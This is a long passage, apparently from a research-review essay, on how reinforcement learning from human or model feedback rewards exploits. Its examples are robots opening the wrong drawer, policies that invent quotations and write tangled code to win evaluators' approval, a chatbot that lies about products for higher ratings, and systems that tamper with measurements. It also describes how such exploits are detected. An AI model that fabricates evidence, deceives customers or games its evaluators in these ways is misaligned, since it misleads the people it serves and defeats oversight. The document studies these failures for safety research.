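Luo and colleagues instead changed the pictures that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, their software restores the stored state for each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction did not name to its starting position, and renders the frame again. The robot and the named objects stay where they were. If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new pictures show the robot arm in front of that drawer, still closed. The method doesn't require new labels or retraining the reward model.

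On the initial policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Because 0.19 was below the overall average of 0.27, the formula predicted that wrong-object failures would no longer become more common. In three training runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as in the control. On the real robot, the resulting policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

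The result was even clearer in the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most damage. Three training runs on the re-rendered frames ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

Two further tests rule out simpler explanations. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, and the three stacking runs trained that way ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks out of 128. The team also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. This reduced drawer successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the original 88. Moving objects back before re-rendering removes the credit for moving the wrong object without punishing harmless contact.

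The repair requires a simulator that can restore and redraw each moment, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. The real-robot trials tested policies that had already learned in simulation, so they don't show how to apply the repair when training takes place on a physical robot.

The evidence for the whole effect also comes from only two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The physical trials covered only the drawer task, and the partly open upper drawer may have been unusually easy to catch. The direction of the effect seems well established for these setups, but the 10.9-point figure may not be typical of other robots or scenes.

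### What carries over to the gripper

Anyone who watched the drawer videos and knew the instruction would see the robot pull the wrong drawer, so the high scores are errors by the reward model. The 2017 gripper, by contrast, probably exploited a mistake by the evaluators themselves. The same formula applies in both cases because it contains only the score. If evaluators preferred clips of a gripper in front of the ball and the reward model learned to score those clips highly, training would favour that position just as it favoured the wrong drawer.

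The formula may not closely describe the 2017 training. For their published robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, but they describe no penalty for moving away from the initial policy. They also refitted the reward model during training, so the scores kept changing, whereas Luo and colleagues kept theirs fixed. If the gripper run used the same method, the formula's exact percentages would not apply, but above-average attempts would still tend to become more common.

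False grasps were probably more common than real ones from the beginning, but this is also an inference, based on OpenAI's statement that its policy begins by acting randomly. Nobody has published how often either kind of grasp happened. The reward also adds up over time steps, so a policy that reached the misleading pose early and held it would have collected a high score at every step.

The formula may even be too favourable to real grasping, because a robot can choose to hover, but an attempted grasp may fail. With the rewards from this section's first example, more than 87.5% of attempts would have to succeed for attempting a grasp to have a higher expected reward than a false grasp the policy can produce every time. This is true even though the reward model correctly scores each real grasp above each false one.

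Luo and colleagues' repair would not have worked for the gripper. The instruction presumably named the object to grasp, so the software would have left both the object and the robot in the picture, and the new picture would have looked the same as the old one. A closer equivalent for this case would be to render the same moment from a second camera.

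## Whether people are fooled when they judge text and code

No one published how many people misread the 2017 gripper clips, and the wrong-drawer experiments measured reward models' errors rather than people's. To measure how often training leads people to misjudge a policy's output, researchers need a task whose correct answer they know but their evaluators don't. Reading questions and programming problems suit this well because existing datasets supply correct answers or thorough tests.

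A hurried reader, like someone watching a short clip from one camera, misses part of the evidence. But text has no optical ambiguity. In a clip, a gripper in front of a ball can look much like one that is holding it, however long the evaluator studies the footage. A wrong answer about a story, by contrast, conflicts with something in the story, and a reader with enough time can find it. Errors in judging text therefore depend on the evaluator's time, effort and skill as well as on what the evaluator receives. Unlike a clip of a gripper, text can also include arguments for approving it.

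### Two tasks and three rewards

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check work that language models produced before and after reinforcement learning. In the forum post *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang calls this study the work most closely related to the theory of perceived return.

The question-answering task uses QUALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy picks an answer and writes an argument for it. In the programming task, which uses the APPS dataset, the policy writes a Python program to solve a problem.

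The team kept three rewards apart:

| | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | the choice matches the dataset's answer | the program passes all of the dataset's tests, 34 on average |
| Human rating | an evaluator with 3 minutes thinks the answer is probably right | an evaluator with 10 minutes thinks the program is probably right |
| Training reward | score from a reward model | the program passes the two easiest tests |

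Here, correctness corresponds to true return and the human rating to perceived return. For question answering, the team tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the general one on 38,716 votes comparing chatbot replies on the public site Chatbot Arena.

The programming experiment used no reward model because there were too few human verdicts to train one. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team imitated them with a reward based on two simple tests. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a policy trains against a weak check like the one people use, not against a reward learned from preferences.

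The policies were small models, Llama-2-7B for questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork and 10 students with Python experience. A trial round had removed careless candidates. The question evaluators could read the whole passage, and the programming evaluators could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew which policy had produced an output.

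### What the evaluators approved

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate in the last row covers only problems that both the initial and the trained policy got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

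With the general reward, practically all the new approvals went to wrong answers. Approval minus correctness equals the share of outputs wrongly approved minus the share wrongly rejected, the identity behind Lang and colleagues' theorem. This difference grew by 11.2 points, because approval rose by 9.4 and correctness fell by 1.8. The sum of the two shares, which is the rate of wrong verdicts, grew by 7.4 points. Wrong approvals must therefore have risen by 9.3 points and wrong rejections fallen by 1.9. With the initial policy as the reference, these changes meet the definition of deceptive inflation.

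Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes with the trained policy, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators. People used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the initial policy's (558 seconds against 540), so they did not try less hard.

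The evaluators had only three minutes, though, and a 5,000-token passage (perhaps 3,700 words) takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so they could only search it for support. They already approved more than 40% of the wrong answers before any reinforcement learning. People seem to lean on supplied answers in other settings too. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice were correct about 18 percentage points less often than people without it, and more confident. Higher stakes did not noticeably reduce the loss of accuracy.

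As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the same problems. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase in false positives. On the question-answering problems, approval barely rose, because the policy had not been trained to explain its answers well and evaluators often chose "unsure".

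### Better arguments for wrong answers

Both the initial and the trained policy invented evidence, but the trained policy's was more convincing. In one case it made up a long quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained policy also argued more consistently than the initial policy, which sometimes revealed its errors by starting out defending one answer and ending up defending the other.

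Some of this change is better writing, since consistency is good when the answer is right. It misled people because they had been treating clumsy writing as a sign of a wrong answer, and training made the writing less clumsy without removing the mistakes.

People judged programs by running a few simple tests and reading the code. The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the policy had never trained on those tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the initial policy's program passed 58.3%. But the initial policy's program had a visible error in a short, clearly named function, while the trained policy's program used tangled loops and passed every test the evaluator tried. Across the wrong programs, the trained policy used fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow.

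### A probe for planted deception

If people can't see that an output is misleading, a probe might still detect it. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Earlier work at Anthropic built one from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by taking the difference between the activations for the answers "yes" and "no" and measuring how far the activations for other outputs lie in that direction. On sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears, the probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% means ranking every bad output above every good one.

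Wen and colleagues strengthened the method with a small neural network and searched over many settings, but their best result on their own trained model was not much better than guessing. They conclude that a detector that works on planted deception may not work on deception nobody planted.

That conclusion is fair but narrow. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets the result as a failure to transfer from one task to another, not as proof that the network contains no signal. There may also have been little deceit to detect. A sleeper agent has learned when to write bad code, whereas a policy that argues well for an honest mistake may have no internal representation of the mistake.

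### What the policy and the reward model never received

Wen and colleagues present their training as a standard pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the study and first reran its code for question answering with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy picked the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The initial policy that Wen's team had released already picked B in 88.5% of cases, which the team had not known.

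The reason was in the code, which cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story was still enough to settle the question, and it judged that 86–89% were not. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time, and the initial policy was already right about 52% of the time. Clues left in the shortened stories might raise that ceiling somewhat, but there was still much more room to improve the arguments than the correctness of the answers.

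Neither reward model received any of the story, so neither could distinguish an invented quotation from a real one. The comparison with the camera is closest at this point in the study, because no amount of care could have recovered the missing information. An appendix table in the original paper omits the story from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's, so readers could hardly have learned from the table what each network received.

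Chandna and colleagues then fixed the training. They gave both networks the full story, switching to Llama-3.1-8B because Llama 2 cannot take such long inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%. (Their appendix gives 36% to 70%, without explaining the difference.) The reward model had help beyond the full story, because its new prompt also relies on software that marks which quotations appear in the text. This removes one of the easiest ways to cheat, but people voting on a website have no such tool.

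In a further run they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it again for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they report that reward hacking had disappeared, on the grounds that accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking, since the text was missing in this run too. Their criterion for hacking is also too strict. A policy that earns more reward at the same accuracy may well have become more persuasive, and only human judges could tell whether it had.

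They did not use any. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model or repeat the programming experiment. Computing time was one reason for these gaps, as each long-context run occupied eight A100 processors for about three days. They did inspect the programming experiment's code, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result.

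### The reply, and what survives

Wen and his co-authors replied in the forum version of the critique. They write that popular training software often truncates inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also point out that they never rewarded or prompted the policy to deceive people, and they describe the study as a model organism, meaning a small example of a failure that researchers build to study it.

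The reply is right that people approve long documents they haven't read, and a reward model fitted to their verdicts will do the same. But even a hurried reader can look up one quotation, which this reward model could not do. The reply also does little to justify hiding the story from the policy. A company might truncate its inputs, but it would probably notice a model that nearly always answered B. Calling the setup a model organism also claims less than the paper's abstract, which describes a "standard RLHF pipeline", and others have read the paper as the abstract describes it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, cites the 9.4-point rise in approval as evidence about RLHF in general.

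The critique does not change the finding that people who had the entire passage approved far more of the policy's wrong answers after it was trained than before. None of these people's judgments had been used to train the policy, so arguments that exploited a reward model also persuaded new evaluators. The programming result seems more reliable than the question-answering one, although its reward came from two tests rather than a model of anyone's preferences.

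These percentages are not a reliable estimate for ordinary RLHF, because when the policy could find the right answer, training mostly taught it to do so. Chandna and colleagues don't deny the underlying incentive, and they note that it has already led products trained on their own users' feedback to mislead people. Repeating the human study with full-length stories would settle much of the argument, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

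### Ratings before and after the outcome

More reading can't improve some judgements, because the evaluator only learns the relevant facts later. For example, a customer who asks a shop's chatbot about a television finds out whether the answer was true only after buying the television. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop in which the chatbot can see every product's features and the customer can't. This setup is much closer to the gripper case than a reading test is.

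The customer's real benefit, or utility, is scored as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

Suppose that no television in the shop has the 8K resolution a customer needs. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing. If it claims that one does, and the customer believes the claim with 80% confidence and expects a score of 0.8 if it is true, the purchase looks worth

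$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.44$$

At that moment, the lie earns a rating of 0.44 and honesty earns 0. After the television arrives, the lie earns −1 and honesty still earns 0. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation therefore simulates the purchase and its outcome before asking for feedback. The chatbot's words can still influence what the customer buys, but not how the product turns out. The equivalent for a grasping robot would be to judge each clip only after the arm had tried to lift the object.

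Liang and colleagues tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement, asked about features or prices, received a reply the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The team counted a return as regret.

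| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings are practically identical, so a company that relied on them would think the chatbots equally good. But the first chatbot's customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with how well customers had actually done only for the second chatbot.

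A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the preferences that trained both chatbots, so the study doesn't show that real customers' ratings would have trained them to lie in the same way. The human test also had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so the 64% regret rate isn't evidence that training increased regret. In simulation, however, utility fell steadily during training on immediate ratings while satisfaction rose.

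*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in chatbot responses. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common in a shopping benchmark. On political questions the increases were smaller, from about 4 points for unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with selected truths) to 10 points for weasel words. These figures don't measure how many people believed the misleading statements.

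## How such exploits are detected

To show that a policy is fooling an evaluator, researchers have to compare two assessments of the same behaviour. Wen and colleagues compared people's ratings with a dataset's answer key, and Luo and colleagues compared a reward model's scores for robot videos with the simulator's record of what had moved.

Four verdicts are worth comparing. The reward model gives a score, and the usual evaluator gives an opinion from the same view that evaluators had during training. A better-informed evaluator judges the same behaviour with something extra, such as a second camera or more time. The ground truth is a direct record of what happened. For three of the exploits described earlier, the verdicts would be:

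| | Reward model | Usual evaluator | Better-informed evaluator | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper in front of the ball | good | good | bad | no grasp |
| Oversaturated image | good | bad | bad | the image itself |
| Wrong drawer opened | good | bad | bad | wrong drawer |

Some of these entries are assumptions, because nobody published a full set of verdicts for any of the three.

Fresh labels from the same evaluators expose the error in the image and drawer examples, because those evaluators already disagree with the reward model. In the gripper example they agree with it, and a disagreement appears only when someone looks from another position.

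A viewer who has the image and the prompt also has all the evidence. An expert could look more carefully, but there is no hidden information to find.

An easy first check is to ask the usual evaluators about clips that the reward model scored highly. If they reject the clips, the reward model is wrong. If they approve, either the behaviour is good or they share the reward model's mistake, and only information they can't see can show which.

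### How many clips to check

If a share $p$ of all clips are exploits, the chance that a random sample of $n$ clips contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, 149 clips give a 95% chance of including at least one exploit. But auditors also have to recognise it. If they recognise only half of the exploits they see, $p$ is in effect 1%, and they need 299 clips. If they watch the gripper through the usual camera and mistake the exploit for success every time, no number of clips is enough.

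Finding no exploits in 149 clips is good evidence that fewer than 2% of clips contain one, as long as the auditors would have recognized an exploit when they saw it. Auditors would have to check more clips, roughly 750, to estimate a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point.

Reviewers can find exploits faster by starting with the highest-scoring clips, because training reinforces the behaviour they show. In their second set of drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues collected 20,992 attempts from the initial policy and from policies at several stages of training. About 17% were wrong-object failures, so a random sample of 16 attempts would contain about three on average. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 were wrong-object failures. However, a sample of top-scoring clips can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate, and it could miss an exploit that scores only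 moderately well.

### Records from a simulator

A simulator can provide something close to the ground truth about whether a policy succeeded. In the stacking task, Luo and colleagues counted a success only if the target cube sat on the block within 6 mm of the correct position and 12 mm of the correct height, tilted by no more than 20 degrees. For the last three control steps, the cube also had to touch the block without touching the gripper. A similar rule for grasping could require both fingers to touch the ball and the ball to rise with the hand.

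Once someone has written the rule, checking another attempt takes almost no effort. But the rule covers only what its author thought of. The team's definition of a wrong-object failure in the drawer task counts pulling the upper drawer further open but not pushing it closed, so they had to report closing movements separately. The team also chose the 20 mm cut-off, although the main result held for every cut-off from 5 to 40 mm.

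A team with a reliable rule might prefer to train on it directly instead of on a learned reward. If the rule is only a partial check, there is good reason to keep it out of the reward, because a policy trained on it could learn to exploit its gaps, and an audit that uses the rule would then stop finding anything.

### A second camera

On a real robot, the obvious way to correct for a misleading camera view is to add another. Several recent studies measure how much this helps, mostly using automated judges instead of people.

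Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, Guardian, to compare pictures from before and after a robot's action and decide whether the action had worked. It showed the clearest gain from extra camera views, with accuracy rising from 72% with one view to 83% with several. When they pasted the pictures into a single grid, the extra views raised accuracy only from 69% to 74%, so a model can have the evidence and still fail to use it. These averages cover all their datasets, including two real-robot tests with a single camera, so they may understate the benefit. Even in a test set recorded with three cameras, Guardian judged that a robot had grasped a plate when it had missed.

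*I-FailSense* (2025) found no benefit from adding a second camera. Its detector was right 90% of the time with an outside camera alone and 88% of the time with a second camera that showed the robot's own viewpoint. The test covered failures where the robot's behaviour didn't match the instruction, such as using the wrong drawer, and one camera usually shows these well enough. A second view should help more when the first one hides something, such as the distance between a gripper and a ball.

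Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, studied that problem. They point out that a cube resting on another cube can look much like a cube standing behind it. They adapted Robometer to estimate how far a robot has progressed through a task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared its estimates with the simulator's record. These are the average errors for a cube-picking task, with one camera well to the side of the scene:

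| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Side camera only | 0.099 |
| Side camera and a fixed camera, estimates averaged | 0.101 |
| Both cameras processed together | 0.037 |
| Both processed together, with camera positions supplied | 0.034 |

The improvement seems to come from combining the views, not from the fixed camera having a better view. The error of an average cannot exceed the average of the two errors, so the one-camera model's error on the fixed camera must have been at least 0.104. However, a model trained only on the fixed camera might have done better than one trained on many positions.

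Averaging estimates across cameras can make them less accurate. Before adaptation, Robometer's estimates from the best single camera had a correlation of 0.79 with actual progress, but averaging them with estimates from the worst camera reduced this to 0.43. For the gripper, averaging a convincing view that scores 0.8 with a side view that scores 0 would give 0.4, which is still higher than the score for a visible miss. An auditor should judge the attempt a failure if any one view clearly shows the gap.

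Tu and colleagues caution that their results do not establish reliable failure detection. Each comparison is based on a single training run, and their real-robot recordings contained no failures.

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how extra camera views affect the trained policy, using simulated humanoids whose reward came partly from video. Going from one camera to four raised the return by 96 to 98 points out of 1,000 on running, sliding and a difficult sitting task, while one camera was enough for standing. In the sitting task, either side camera alone worked better than either of the other two, because the distance between robot and chair is easier to see from the side. In the running task, though, one well-placed camera did better than the mixture of all four. These comparisons are rough, because each setting had only three runs and the results varied widely between them.

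One method has the software pick one of four cameras at random for each recorded episode, so it requires no more rendering than a single view. The same approach would suit human evaluators. A gripper that appears to succeed from only one of the four cameras would look wrong in most clips, and evaluators would need to watch each episode only once.

Published scores can't always be compared this way. Google DeepMind (2026) tested its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model on detecting success from one view and from several, but the two tests contain different examples.

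### What video leaves out

Whether a robot has succeeded at a task can be hard to see from any angle. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 vision-language models could judge success from recordings of 2,197 robot attempts, drawn from 14 public sources. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 77%, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing gives 50%.

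The models did well when the outcome depended on an object's movement, but performed close to chance when it depended on physical contact. On one set of assembly tasks, none scored above 60%. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", the same mistake people supposedly made with the gripper. Researchers also use such models to provide rewards, so the mistake could occur in training as well as in an audit.

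A judge of this quality is also a poor way to search for rare exploits. Suppose it correctly classifies 77% of exploits and 77% of harmless clips. Among 1,000 clips with 20 exploits, it would flag about 15 exploits and 225 harmless clips, so a person would have to check about 16 flagged clips for each real exploit.

Touch and force sensors could supply the missing evidence. If a gripper closes on a 7 cm ball, its fingers stop 7 cm apart, and if they close completely, they are holding nothing. A force sensor in the wrist could register the ball's weight. Four of the FailBench sources recorded force or sound, but the judges saw only video, so the results can't show how much these signals would have helped. Sensors also add hardware and calibration, and they don't identify the object, since the wrong cube would produce much the same readings as the right one.

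Longer clips are a simpler remedy, though they take more of the evaluator's time. If the clip continues until the robot tries to lift the ball, the evaluator can see from almost any angle that the gripper is empty. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports a similar change, from separate snapshots to continuous video, to catch things that go wrong partway through a task.

Sometimes the evidence is in the recording but takes up very few pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model mark the area that would decide the outcome, cropped the video to that area, and gave it to the same judge. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose 11 points on one simulated source and fell on several others.

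Expert reviewers help when the usual evaluators lack knowledge, but they help little when the video doesn't show whether the policy succeeded, because a roboticist watching the same 1.5-second clip sees the same pixels. They are also expensive, so samples are small. Navasardyan and colleagues note that robot researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real-world trials. With 25 trials, an exploit that occurs 2% of the time has only a 40% chance of appearing.

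### Warning signs in the existing labels

One way to look for exploits without collecting new data is to measure disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Disagreement can reveal outputs unlike any that the evaluators have judged, but not a mistake that the evaluators made consistently, because every model learned that mistake from their judgments.

Judges with different origins can still lack the same evidence. In FailBench, a majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best model alone in that test, and only 55% on the assembly tasks. The gain was small even though two models' errors overlapped by only 28% on average, which suggests that a vote would correct many of them. With two models that nearly always answered "failure" excluded, the remaining eleven all misjudged the same 59 attempts.

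Choosing a reward model by its validation accuracy, the share of held-out human choices it predicts correctly, can favor a model that has learned the evaluators' mistakes. Suppose 40 of 1,000 held-out comparisons pair a visible miss with a hovering gripper that only appears to grasp the object, and evaluators chose the hovering gripper every time. A reward model that has learned this mistake can score 100%. One that correctly gives both clips the same low reward would do no better than chance on those 40, so it would score about 98% even if it predicted every other choice correctly.

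*RoboReward* (2026) provides good evidence that a reward model's accuracy matters when the labels are right. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained reward models on three simulated tasks and measured how far their scores were from the simulator's own measure of progress. More accurate models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The labels came from the simulator, not from people who could be misled by a camera view. The result therefore supports testing reward models against the true outcome rather than against more of the same human answers.

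Even with correct labels, a test can overstate a model's accuracy if it resembles the model's training data. In tests by Pacaud and colleagues, Guardian did at least as well as the general model GPT-4o at judging actions on all three real-robot benchmarks. In FailBench, Guardian scored 63% and GPT-4o scored 69%. Guardian led 85% to 57% on a source from the same collection of robot recordings and artificial failures that had supplied part of its training data.

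If the software records evaluators' "can't tell" answers, they might point to an ambiguous view. A sudden rise in these answers as a policy improves would be suspicious, because better performance should usually be easier to judge. But evaluators won't give this answer if they are convinced by a robot that only appears to grasp an object.

Disagreement between evaluators also cannot expose a false grasp that looks identical to a real one to everyone, because people will disagree equally often about both. It can, however, reveal a flaw that only a minority notice. Suppose one evaluator in ten notices the gripper's shadow and rejects the clip. If three people judge it independently, there is a 27% chance that they disagree, but less than a 3% chance that the majority rejects it. A team that stores only the majority's answer therefore loses most of the evidence that something is wrong.

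### How easy failures hide a weak spot

A single accuracy figure can also look good because most failures are easy to recognise. Luo and colleagues measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 when every success outscores every failure, and 0.5 when scores are random.

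For the drawer policy trained only on demonstrations, Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, with an AUROC of 0.850. But it did barely better than chance (0.539) at separating successes from the 72 failures, out of 424, in which the robot had opened the wrong drawer. For the other 352 failures, in most of which the robot had accomplished little, the AUROC was 0.914.

The overall figure is a weighted average of the other two:

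$$0.850 = \frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914$$

This is exact apart from rounding, because AUROC is an average over all pairs of a success and a failure, and 72 of every 424 pairs involve the wrong drawer. The overall AUROC would have been 0.93 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure below every success, and still 0.76 if it had ranked them all above.

Rarer exploits are even harder to see. If only 2% of failures involved the wrong drawer and all of them outscored every success, the overall AUROC would be 0.98 × 0.914, or about 0.90. That is higher than Robometer's actual figure, even though the reward model would be wrong about every exploit.

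The second set of drawer experiments came close to such a reversal. Wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes (AUROC 0.372), although the overall AUROC was 0.813.

The team also rescored the same videos with a different instruction. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. It had apparently learned to recognise drawer-opening without connecting the words to a particular drawer. This test needs no new recordings, so anyone who uses a reward model that takes instructions could run it. A simple correction based on the test, subtracting the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one, still ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

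### A check before training

A low AUROC for one kind of failure doesn't show whether training will make it more common, because that depends on what the failure replaces. Luo and colleagues therefore propose a check based on the reweighting formula. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they would replace, the check predicts that training will make them more common.

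In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure competes with every other kind of attempt. The last column below compares training on each reward with training on the simulator's own measure, in percentage points:

| Reward | Average score, wrong-object failures | Average score, all attempts | Extra wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | +9.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | +9.7 |
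| Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | +9.2 |
| Robometer, second initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | +5.3 |
| Robometer, other objects put back | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.0 |

The check was right in all five drawer experiments and all four stacking experiments, where the false stack competes only with the correct one. The team made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is a strong record, but the experiments are closely related. They cover two tasks and one type of failure, and four of the drawer experiments began from the same policy.

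The table also shows that the check predicts the direction of the change in wrong-object failures but not its size. A difference of 0.07 in average score went with a 9.2-point increase in these failures, while a difference of 0.36 went with a 5.3-point increase. The difference predicted the size better in the team's smaller experiments, where the policy chose among fixed noise sequences. Across the drawer runs with Robometer, its correlation with the change in wrong-object failures was 0.80, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures.

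The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person could label the videos of those 120 to 512 attempts by hand. In the real-robot recordings, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all the policy's attempts, so the check would have given the right warning there too.

The main weakness of this check is that someone has to name the type of failure in advance. Opening the wrong drawer is easy to anticipate in a scene with several drawers. It is harder to anticipate that a policy will hold the gripper on the line between the camera and the ball, and a person labeling the attempts through that same camera would count them as successes. The check would probably have flagged the 2017 exploit if the labels had come from a simulator or a side view, but anyone who knew to collect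 those labels would already have suspected the problem.

The failure also has to occur in the initial policy's attempts. If it happens once in 200 attempts, a sample of 120 has a 55% chance of containing none, and a sample of 512 has an 8% chance. A behaviour that appears only during training won't show up in any number of attempts collected beforehand, so the audits have to continue as the policy changes.

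### When every camera can be fooled

Everything so far assumes that some source of information remains reliable. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu drop this assumption in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond, while people judge its plans by the camera footage. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond but leaves a picture of it in front of the camera produces the same footage as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

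The owners could install more cameras, but a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that looks successful on those too. The reward model would then score the plan highly, both the usual evaluator and the better-informed one would approve it, and nobody would have access to the ground truth showing that it had failed.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask whether people could get the answer from the system itself. If it can predict the effects of its plans, its internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. They consider training a second component, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions about the vault.

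The difficulty is that people can only supply training answers for cases they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. One translates what the system has represented about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They agree whenever the footage is accurate but differ when someone has tampered with the camera, which is the case the owners care about.

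*When Your AIs Deceive You* describes detecting such exploits as an unsolved problem. Its theory also leaves out a related problem, because it assumes that what evaluators see depends only on the state of the world and not directly on the policy's actions. This assumption excludes, for example, an AI system that manages someone's savings and reports gains that never happened.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to study the problem experimentally. It presents four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, a detector must decide whether the outcome was real or the measurements were false. Some techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. We can learn little about current models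 from the scores, but the basic design would still be useful for testing them.

When reliable labels are expensive, a team can collect a few and combine them with many ordinary ones. The simplest use is to correct a measured success rate. Suppose evaluators approve 6,000 of 10,000 clips, and experts check a random 200 of the approved clips using footage from a second camera. If they find 30 false grasps, about 15% of the approvals are wrong, or roughly 900 clips, give or take about 300. A smaller sample of the rejected clips would show how many real grasps the evaluators missed.

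Using the good labels for training is harder because the ordinary ones can outweigh them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between a real grasp and a false one. In 980 of them, evaluators can't see the difference and choose at random. In the other 20, experts always choose the real grasp. The real grasp then wins about 51% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward difference of only 0.04. Counting each expert label 49 times would raise the real grasp's share of wins to 75% and the reward difference to 1.1. With or without this weighting, the reward model can learn the difference only if its input distinguishes the two grasps.

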